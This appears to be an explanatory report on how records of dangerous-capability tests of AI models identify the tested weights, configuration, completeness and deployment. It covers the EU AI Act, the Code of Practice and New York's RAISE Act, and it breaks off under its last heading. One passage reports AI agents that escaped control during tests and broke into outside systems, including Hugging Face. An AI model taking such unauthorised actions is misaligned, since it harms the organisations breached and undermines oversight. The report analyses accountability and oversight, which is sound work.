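# Records and attestations showing which AI model was tested and how

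## What a record of an AI test has to prove

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside laboratory runs on a model to find out what it can do and how it responds to particular requests. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities look for skills such as writing working attack code or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies use the results to decide on releases, and lawmakers have begun to demand them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act both require risk assessments of certain advanced models. Regulators, auditors and courts generally check these assessments after the test is over, so they have to rely on records made at the time.

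Repeating the test would be better evidence, but outsiders can seldom do it. They would need the original prompts, the procedure for drawing out the capability, the test software and access to the model. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) notes that all of these may be sensitive. Even an inspector with full access would need records showing which file to load and which settings to use.

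Querying a closed model's public service does not show an outsider which model the developer tested. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the outsider can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal that the service has changed but cannot identify the tested model. If a model's weights are public, the outsider can instead compare the service's answers statistically with those from a downloaded copy.

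Without a verifiable record, only the developer's own account of the test remains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that unverified self-reported results give "very little confidence". *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) criticizes the current practice, in which developers release models and ask the public to trust test results without evidence.

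### The four links

Ristea and Mavroudis split a safety claim into two assertions. Somebody tested a particular system and found that it had some property; and the system that people now reach under the same name is that system. For dangerous-capability tests it helps to divide the first assertion further, because it can go wrong in several places. The result is a chain of four links:

1. *Weights.* The developer tested these weights.
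2. *Configuration.* The developer tested them in this configuration.
3. *Completeness.* These are all the runs, with their results.
4. *Deployment.* The tested model is the one the developer deployed.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. They usually release only one of many checkpoints, so the statement "we tested the model" doesn't identify which one was tested. The choice can greatly affect the results. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to twelve checkpoints of the open model family OLMo 3. They judged 39.0% of answers unsafe at the starting checkpoint, 3.0% partway along one branch of training, and 3.9% at the end of that branch.

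A record can identify the checkpoint by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. A verifier recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the record. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype for documenting training runs, works this way. A manifest covers a whole test by listing all its files, each with its hash.

A hash only identifies a file. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) stresses that it carries no information about how the file was made, so an attacker inside a training cluster could produce a sabotaged checkpoint with valid documentation. A hash printed in a report also doesn't show that the testers loaded that file. Somebody has to vouch that they did, usually with a digital signature. The signer applies a secret key to a document to produce a code that anyone can check with the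 matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this text and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the text is true.

**Configuration.** The test configuration is everything other than the weights that affects a result: the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message), the tools, the sampling settings that control how random each answer is, whether safeguards are on, the number of attempts, and the scoring code. Latif and colleagues kept the weights of several Qwen3 models fixed and changed only whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The unsafe rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% at one model size but by only 1.7 percentage points at the largest, so a setting's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

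These details belong in the evaluation log, the file a test run produces, which contains the run's settings, the model's inputs and outputs, and the scores. For example, the log in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) includes the system prompt, the complete text sent to the model at each step, every tool call, and every change to the files in the workspace. It also records two model names per run, the one the tester requested and the one the provider reported, because the same name may not always refer to the same model.

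**Completeness.** A log can be good evidence that a run took place, but it is no evidence that it was the only run. Suppose a developer lets a model attempt a break-in task fifty times and ten attempts succeed. If the developer keeps only the forty failures (selective keeping), it can report a success rate of zero, and all forty logs will be genuine, correctly hashed and properly signed.

Detecting missing runs requires a count from a source other than the logs. A plan that fixes the number of runs in advance would provide one, and the reporting scheme in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for reporting commitments before the test begins. Given time, an auditor may also find missing runs in other ways. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect an audit lasting months, with samples of logs and staff interviews, to be able to detect cherry-picked results. In an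 audit of a few weeks, they write, auditors take the company's statements "largely at face value".

**Deployment.** The public uses a service made up of model weights, prompts, filters, tools and the software that routes requests. The developer can change any of these without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the one in the published safety evaluation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved problem. Companies could close part of this gap if they chose to, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash of its contents.

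A company's internal records can cover much more. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a system for further training DeepSeek-V4 models in which software writes one manifest when it converts the trained checkpoint for use and another when it deploys the model. Staff can use these manifests to trace a running service back to a training run, but the reference linking a test to a deployment is optional.

### Two things called attestation

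The word "attestation" has two unrelated meanings in this subject. An officer attestation is a signed statement by a named company officer that the company met a duty or that a record is true. It carries weight because the officer could lose their position and perhaps face a legal penalty if the statement is false. An officer can vouch for any of the four links, including completeness, but the statement is only as reliable as the officer's honesty and knowledge, and the officer may know about the tests only from what staff report.

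In hardware attestation, a chip uses a key inside it to sign a statement of which code and data the operator loaded, so no person has to vouch for it. This is usually combined with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. If a developer tests a model in such an area and later serves it from one, the hashes in the two statements should match, and a change to the weights or the serving code will show as a mismatch. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described the technique as close to ready for production.

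Hardware attestation provides evidence for the weights and deployment links, and for whatever part of the configuration sits inside the protected area. It doesn't show whether the test was a good one, or whether the developer ran many others on different machines. Ristea and Mavroudis add that it gives no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues use both senses of "attestation" in one table. Staff attestations about training appear at their lowest level of audit assurance, and hardware attestation appears at their highest, which they thought infeasible in January 2026.

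### One model from March to release

An invented model shows how the links come under strain in ordinary engineering work, with no bad intent on anyone's part.

| Step | What the developer does | What exists afterwards | Links at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Tests checkpoint A with safeguards off | Logs of tests on A | Weights, configuration, completeness |
| April | Trains A further | Checkpoint B, with a new hash | Deployment |
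| May | Compresses B for cheaper serving | File C, with a third hash | Deployment |
| Release | Puts a filter in front of C | A public service: C plus filter | Deployment |

Testing without safeguards in March is a sensible choice because it shows roughly how bad things could get if the safeguards failed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to such versions for that reason. The record is sound if it gives A's hash, states that the safeguards were off and includes every attempt. If it calls the subject "the pre-release model" instead of giving the hash, it no longer identifies which weights were tested. If it omits the state of the safeguards, a later reader may compare the score with one from a test that had them on. If an engineer deletes the runs that crashed, nobody can check afterwards whether the deleted runs were crashes or unwelcome successes.

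Even if April's training is meant only to make the model better at spreadsheets, it produces different weights, and the March logs remain true only of A. Nobody can assume that the new weights would get better or worse safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless further training can worsen or improve measured safety, depending on the benchmark and on who or what does the scoring.

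In May the developer quantizes the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, and checks only that the answers still read well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this kind of check on 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. But these models were small, with at most about seven billion weights, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the wider findings as mixed, with moderate compression sometimes making a model harder to manipulate. A falling refusal rate also matters for the product people will use, but refusals don't measure skill, so it does not show that C is any better at break-ins than A was.

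Some compression doesn't change the weights file, so a verifier who compared only the hashes of the weights would not detect it. For example, serving software can compress the intermediate values that a model holds in memory while it writes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that in eleven models, the largest with 72 billion weights, this could sharply degrade safety behaviour without showing up on a standard quality measure.

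Once the filter is added, the developer can reasonably argue that the March test showed the worst case, and that the released service can only be safer because it is the same model with a filter on top. This argument holds only if April's training did not add to the model's skill, the filter works, and the developer keeps it on for every customer. The March record does not establish any of these conditions. Brundage and colleagues warn that relaxing a filter's threshold, or changing the routing for some users, can materially alter the risk even when the checkpoint stays the same. So the deployment link needs either matching hashes and a matching configuration in the test and in deployment, or fresh tests of B and C that support the inference from A.

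### Missing, false, or true of something else

The simplest failure is a missing record. For example, nobody noted the number of attempts in March, or somebody deleted checkpoint A over the summer, leaving a hash but no file to compare it with. In late 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version later replaced it. Retention duties, which legally require keeping specified records for a specified time, are meant to prevent such gaps.

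A false record is harder to deal with, and hashes and signatures offer only limited help. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) separates the question of whether the stored data are still what the computer produced from the question of whether the computer did the work honestly. Matching hashes can answer the first question only if somebody hashed the data before anyone changed them. If a developer edits a log and then hashes it, the edited log will pass every later hash check. If a developer keeps only the favorable logs and claims they are complete, the other logs are missing and the claim is false.

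A record can be accurate but describe the wrong system, even if nobody was dishonest, and checking the record itself won't reveal the mismatch. The March file may be flawless, with A's hash, every log and a valid signature, while the public uses C behind a filter. Brundage and colleagues describe a company-wide version of this problem, which they call portfolio blindness, in which an audit correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal model that nobody showed the auditors. The finding then misleads anyone who takes it to cover the whole company.

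The same thing can happen inside a test. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), an audit of sequence models, describes three false all-clears that were nearly published because the models had loaded in a broken state and gave no signal. Accurate logs of those runs would have recorded a clean result. The remedy was to plant known faults in each loaded checkpoint and accept a clean verdict only if the test caught them. For checkpoint A, a similar precaution would be to include a few harmless tasks that the developer knows the model can do, run them under the same settings as the dangerous ones, and keep those logs too.

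## The European Union's ten-year records

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply general-purpose AI models, to document their tests of those models. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, and other companies can build them into their own products. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, meaning that those capabilities could cause harm that spreads widely through the Union. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

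### What the Act requires

Article 53 of the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires providers to draw up technical documentation of their models, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. For a model with systemic risk, these include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, and of any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, document the adversarial tests, and record and report serious incidents.

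All of this is documentation that the provider writes about its tests. Neither the two articles nor the annex mentions evaluation logs, so a provider that accurately described the March tests of checkpoint A and then deleted every transcript could argue that it had complied. The two articles don't set a retention period either. Article 54 sets one for providers based outside the Union, which must appoint a representative inside it. The representative must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

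### What the Code adds

Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers systemic risk and sets out ten commitments for signatories, the providers that have signed the code.

The main document is the Safety and Security Model Report. A signatory writes it before putting the model on the market and gives the AI Office access by the time of release, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The report contains the provider's reasons for accepting the risks and "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It also describes how the provider ran and scored the tests and how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. The provider must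 include the system prompt, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The report can therefore cover both the March test with safeguards off and the later service with a filter.

A signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory supplies an interim report that gives its reasons for going ahead with the model but can omit the section on evaluation results. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the detailed results.

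Measure 10.1 of the chapter requires each signatory to draw up detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its safety mitigations, and "the model evaluations conducted pursuant to this Chapter, including their results and strategies". The signatory must give these to the AI Office on request and keep them for "at least 10 years after the model has been placed on the market". Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. It's unclear whether the ten years apply to records of these decisions, because the requirement comes after the sentence on retention and signatories may wait for a request before compiling the information.

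The Code's Transparency chapter also sets a ten-year record-keeping duty. Signatories must fill in a Model Documentation Form, keep it current and protect it from unauthorised changes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, the form covers the model's name, version and release date, its architecture, its training methods and data, and the computing power and energy used. The results of dangerous-capability tests go in the Model Report instead.

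Signatories need to keep documentation of serious incidents for only five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. Samwald and colleagues explain that providers should record this information before anything goes wrong because, by the time a company learns of an incident, the relevant information is often "dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

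### Five samples and no logs

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report containing "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcripts that materially shaped their understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more, they must supply a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples.

Five samples let a reader see what the tasks looked like and whether the model made a real attempt at them, but they are too few to check a success rate. Of the fifty break-in attempts described earlier, ten succeeded. If the provider draws five of the fifty at random, there is a 31% chance that none of the five shows a success. If only one of the fifty had succeeded, the chance would be 90%. The provider also makes the draw itself, and the chapter gives no way to check that the draw was random or covered every attempt, so the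 provider could still choose which samples to keep.

The AI Office's right to ask for more samples is a stronger check, but it works only if the provider still has the logs. The chapter doesn't expressly require signatories to keep complete evaluation logs for ten years or any other period. Someone could read "results" in Measure 10.1 to include transcripts, but the measure calls for a description. A careful signatory would keep the logs anyway, because without them it could answer a later request only by rerunning the tests, and the new outputs would not be samples of the original test.

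The Code does require evaluations to be reproducible, which Samwald and colleagues define as the ability to get consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions. Their glossary gives examples of how a provider may demonstrate this, such as having independent parties reproduce the results or securely releasing test data, code and details of the test environment to the AI Office. Since these are only examples, a provider could rely on a successful peer review and never hand over its test code. New York enacted and then repealed a stronger rule, a direct duty to keep whatever an outsider would need to repeat the test.

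Outside evaluators may hold some of the logs. Signatories generally have to engage independent evaluators, and must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without their permission. A provider can't edit or delete entries in logs that only the evaluator has. But the chapter sets no retention period for evaluators, and a signatory doesn't have to engage them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

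### Which model, and what happens when it changes

The Model Report must describe the versions that are on the market or soon will be, and how their risks and safeguards differ. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. Checkpoint A can therefore belong in the report even though the public never uses it.

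The Safety and Security chapter doesn't require a hash of the tested checkpoint. The Model Documentation Form has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, if available, such as a hash for models the provider distributes as files or a web address for models it hosts. Both concern the released model, so the AI Office couldn't use either to determine which checkpoint the testers loaded in March.

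A signatory also does not have to keep the checkpoint itself. The chapter's security measures include an internal registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, which could help an inspector find checkpoint A. But the registry is meant to prevent theft, and securely deleting the weights is one way to end the security duties.

In the invented case, all the changes come before release. The provider must complete a full risk assessment before it puts C on the market, but it need not repeat any parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It could decide that the March results for A are still appropriate. The report has to explain how scores compare across model versions, so an attentive official could ask which version produced each result if the provider hasn't said.

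After release, a signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include material changes in capability from further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish the update and a new full assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. Each update carries a version number and a date that identify the report, not the model.

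The provider decides whether a change is material. A provider that compressed its model after release and checked only the quality of the answers could conclude in good faith that nothing important had changed. Kadadekar's results show how that conclusion could be wrong, at least for small models.

### Providers that have not signed

A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. It must have the Annex XI documentation ready for the AI Office, and if its model carries systemic risk, it must also document its adversarial tests and serious incidents. It doesn't have to use the Model Report format, supply five samples per evaluation or follow Measure 10.1. If the provider is based outside the Union, its representative must keep the Annex XI documentation for ten years, but the Act sets no fixed period for providers based inside the Union.

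Non-signatories may have less freedom in practice than this suggests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A non-signatory would then have to explain why its own records are as good as those the Code prescribes. Even for signatories, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

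### Different rules for high-risk systems

The Act sets a second ten-year period, easily confused with the first, for high-risk AI systems. These are products or tools for sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Union's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* (2024) requires the provider of such a system to keep its technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

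Under Article 12, high-risk systems must also generate logs automatically while they run. Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep any of these logs under their control for at least six months. The logs record how a system is used, so they might show what a hiring tool did on a particular day, but they wouldn't contain a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities.

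These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

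| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation of a general-purpose model | The representative of a provider based outside the Union | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Description of evaluations and their results (Measure 10.1) | Code signatories, for models with systemic risk | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Documentation of serious incidents (Measure 9.4) | Code signatories, for models with systemic risk | Five years after the incident or the document, whichever is later |
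| Technical documentation of a high-risk system (Article 18) | The system's provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system (Article 19) | The system's provider, if it controls the logs | Six months |

### How the Commission can obtain records

The Commission's basic tool is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and the deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also fine a provider for not answering. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

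If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the details. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and this may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's access, so that the provider can't see which tests the Commission runs.

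This is the strongest check in the European system, because the Commission no longer has to rely on the provider's description. If checkpoint A still exists, officials could load it, compute its hash and test it again, then do the same with C. The results would show how both models perform now, but not how many attempts the provider made in March or what happened in runs it deleted.

Documents that providers send to the Commission must carry a qualified electronic signature, a regulated type of digital signature that identifies the signer. If the Commission can't verify the signature, it treats the document as not received. This prevents later disputes about which text the provider sent.

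The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if it continued, from its end. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Code's five-year minimum for keeping incident records could therefore end while the Commission can still impose a fine. The Commission may also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of "incomplete, incorrect, or misleading information".

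A regulator also needs some reason to suspect that a record is wrong. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge of a provider. It also describes a complaints channel for companies that build on another firm's model and suspect that firm of neglecting its duties, including documentation. An employee who saw a colleague delete runs may be the only person who can tell the AI Office that seemingly complete logs are missing runs.

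### Requests since August 2026

The AI Office began sending requests within a month of gaining its powers, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler and on 29 August according to Mondaq. It asked one group, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

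Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request. However, Mondaq describes the August requests, which went to providers of general-purpose models, as legally binding.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient,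 but doesn't say what was missing.

The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon about the questions. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Duties to record and report incidents are of little use in such cases, because a company can't document an incident it hasn't noticed.

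The questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the Union, and the changes the companies had since made to their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no fine by then.

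These cases may also settle whether the duty to keep records applies to tests on unreleased models. The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies broadly, the Act might not require records of some of the tests in which dangerous behaviour first appears. Signatories' commitments under the Code would still apply, because the Code covers development before release. But the Model Report and the ten-year period both depend on a model going on the market, and some tested models never do.

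### Who writes and stores the evidence

One argument for the Code is that it is flexible. It requires state-of-the-art evaluation methods but lets a provider use an alternative if it can justify that the alternative works as well or better. Evaluation methods change quickly, so a law that prescribed particular tests or file formats would soon hold providers to outdated ones. The Code also allows smaller companies to report in less detail.

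The other argument is about confidentiality. A transcript in which a model completes an attack or explains how to make a weapon is dangerous in itself, and thieves would want to steal a central archive of such transcripts. Under the Code, the AI Office receives an unredacted report with a few samples, while the public gets at most a summary without the sensitive parts. The Act also requires the AI Office to protect confidential information. These are good reasons not to send every log to the AI Office, but they don't justify letting a provider delete its logs, since it could keep them on its own secure machines.

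Critics object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and they want the Union to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their open letter to the Union's leaders, which came from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

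The criticism applies less to the Model Report than to the files behind it. Once the AI Office has a copy of the report, the provider can't rewrite its account after an incident without creating a discrepancy between the two versions. But the provider keeps the Measure 10.1 descriptions and any logs until somebody asks for them, and it could alter them before then. The Transparency chapter's protection against unauthorised changes doesn't help much, because the provider decides which changes to authorise.

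Signatories could narrow this gap without giving up confidentiality. If the Model Report included the hash of a manifest listing every log file, the AI Office could later detect any edit to those files without storing them. The provider could still leave unwelcome runs off the manifest, but only before release, when it may not yet know which runs an investigator will ask about.

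## New York's duty to keep repeatable test records, and its repeal

New York originally went further than the European Code on repeatable tests. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, required large developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the Act's entire text and removed this requirement.

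### The clause and its Californian source

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) became law in December. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, which it defined by the very large amount of computation used in training. Before deploying such a model, the developer had to record, "as and when reasonably possible", information on the specific tests and results behind its risk assessments, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep this record for as long as the model stayed deployed, plus five years.

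Most of the wording matches the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Both texts use the phrase "as and when reasonably possible", cover "specific tests and test results", and require records to be kept for five years beyond the period of use. Their ten words about replication are identical. New York's drafters almost certainly copied the clause, but they also widened it. SB 1047 covered the tests used in one assessment of whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm such as mass casualties, while New York's clause covered every assessment that the section or the developer's own safety protocol required.

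SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor, with access to unredacted materials, to check the developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The New York State Senate's first print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from March of that year, also required a yearly audit. The final print, which PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates to 9 June, drops the audit and narrows the record-keeping clause, which had originally covered "any assessment of the frontier model", whether or not the assessment was required.

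Without the audit, nobody was assigned to read the test records that New York required. The attorney general could demand the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, and the protocol had to describe the testing procedure in detail. The Act gave no similar right to the test records, so the attorney general would have had to sue or use powers from other laws to see them. Failing to keep the records was still a violation, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

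The clause also gave developers some choice over which records to keep, because it covered only tests "used in" a required assessment. A developer could call a test with an unfavorable result exploratory, leave it out of the assessment and keep no record of it. Another provision limited this by banning developers from knowingly making materially misleading omissions in documents produced under the section. But the attorney general could have enforced that ban only after learning that the omitted test existed.

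### Eight days in force

Public tracker entries differ on whether the December text ever applied. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists it as in force from 19 March 2026. The same organisation's entry for the amended law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives 1 January 2027. Both dates can be right under the effective-date clauses of the two bills.

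The December text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment cleared the second chamber of the legislature on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March, too late to stop the December text from taking effect.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), moves the start date of the December text to 1 January 2027. This change took effect immediately, with no provision to backdate it. The amendment also repeals the December article and replaces it with a new one, but only from the day the December text takes effect, which is now 1 January 2027. On the plain wording, the duty to keep repeatable test records was in force from 19 to 26 March 2026. The amendment then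 suspended the duty and will repeal it on the day it would otherwise have returned.

Under the amended sentence, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Mondaq's account also gives that date as the start. A lawyer could argue that the December text remains in force until the end of 2026 because a new start date cannot undo a start that has already happened, but this reading fits badly with the amended sentence.

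The eight days probably mattered little, because the duty arose before deployment and so chiefly concerned any large developer deploying a frontier model in that time. The amendment has no rule for breaches during those days. The repealed text can still mislead people who look it up, because AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a database copy of the Assembly's identical bill, marks it as enacted and includes the full test-record clause.

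### What the amended Act requires instead

The new article closely follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Both laws place their main duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

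Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". The retention requirement is worded the same way in both states. New York's amended article contains no other retention duty.

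The duty to keep redacted information is a poor substitute for the repealed clause, because it covers only what the developer removed from a published document. If a draft transparency report states that a model answered 46% of a set of biology questions correctly and the developer redacts the figure, it must keep that figure for five years. If the draft says only that the model stayed below the company's threshold, the developer has no figure to redact, so this duty doesn't require it to keep one. A developer can therefore keep fewer records by writing vaguer reports.

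Neither state's text says when the new five-year period begins. If it begins at publication, it could end while the public is still using the model. The repealed clause would have required developers to keep the records until five years after the model was withdrawn.

Enforcement is weaker as well. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Destroying the unredacted information is not a listed violation. The attorney general could argue that a redacted report is not "compliant" if the developer has destroyed the original, but a court might not agree. The amended Act also doesn't give officials an express right to inspect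 the original.

The penalty for breaking one's own framework could indirectly restore a duty to keep records. If a developer's framework promises to keep complete logs of every dangerous-capability test, deleting them would be a violation. But the developer writes the framework, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less, and it can revise the framework later as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

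The ban on false statements gives companies reasons both to keep records and to discard them. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest developer would want records showing why it believed what it published, but a dishonest one would want to get rid of any record that contradicts its public statement.

### One biology evaluation under three rules

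In the earlier invented example, the developer tested checkpoint A, an unreleased model, in March with its safeguards off. The developer also gave it forty questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The model answered each question five times and could use a web search service. A model from another company scored the 200 answers and marked 46% correct. The developer's threshold for concern was 50%, so it judged the risk acceptable and published a short summary.

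The developer would have different items on file two years later under each rule. In the table, "kept" means only that the developer had to have the item, because none of the three texts gives officials an express right to inspect test records.

| What the inspector wants | Repealed New York clause | Amended RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General account of the test method | In the safety protocol, which the state could demand | In the published framework, as far as the developer describes it | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
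| The result | Kept | Published in summary, possibly without the figure | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| Questions and scoring instructions | Kept | Kept only if redacted from a published document | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| System prompt, search settings, attempts per question | Kept, if reasonably possible to record | Kept only if redacted from a published document | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
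| All 200 answers | Unclear | Kept only if redacted from a published document | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| Checkpoint A or its hash | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the publication rules |
| Summary of the risk from staff using A internally | No separate duty | Sent to the state every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Sent to the state every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses |

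The repealed clause would have helped an inspector most in checking how the test was configured. The test records would have shown how many times the model tried each question and whether it could search the web, which a published summary can omit. The clause would have helped much less in identifying the model's weights, because a developer could describe every step of the test without recording which checkpoint it had loaded.

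The 200 answers are a borderline case. The clause covered "test results", and a lawyer for the state could argue that the answers are the results. The developer could reply that the score is the result, and that nobody needs the old answers to run the procedure again. If the developer won, the inspector could not check whether the scoring model had marked good answers as wrong.

### What it takes to repeat a test

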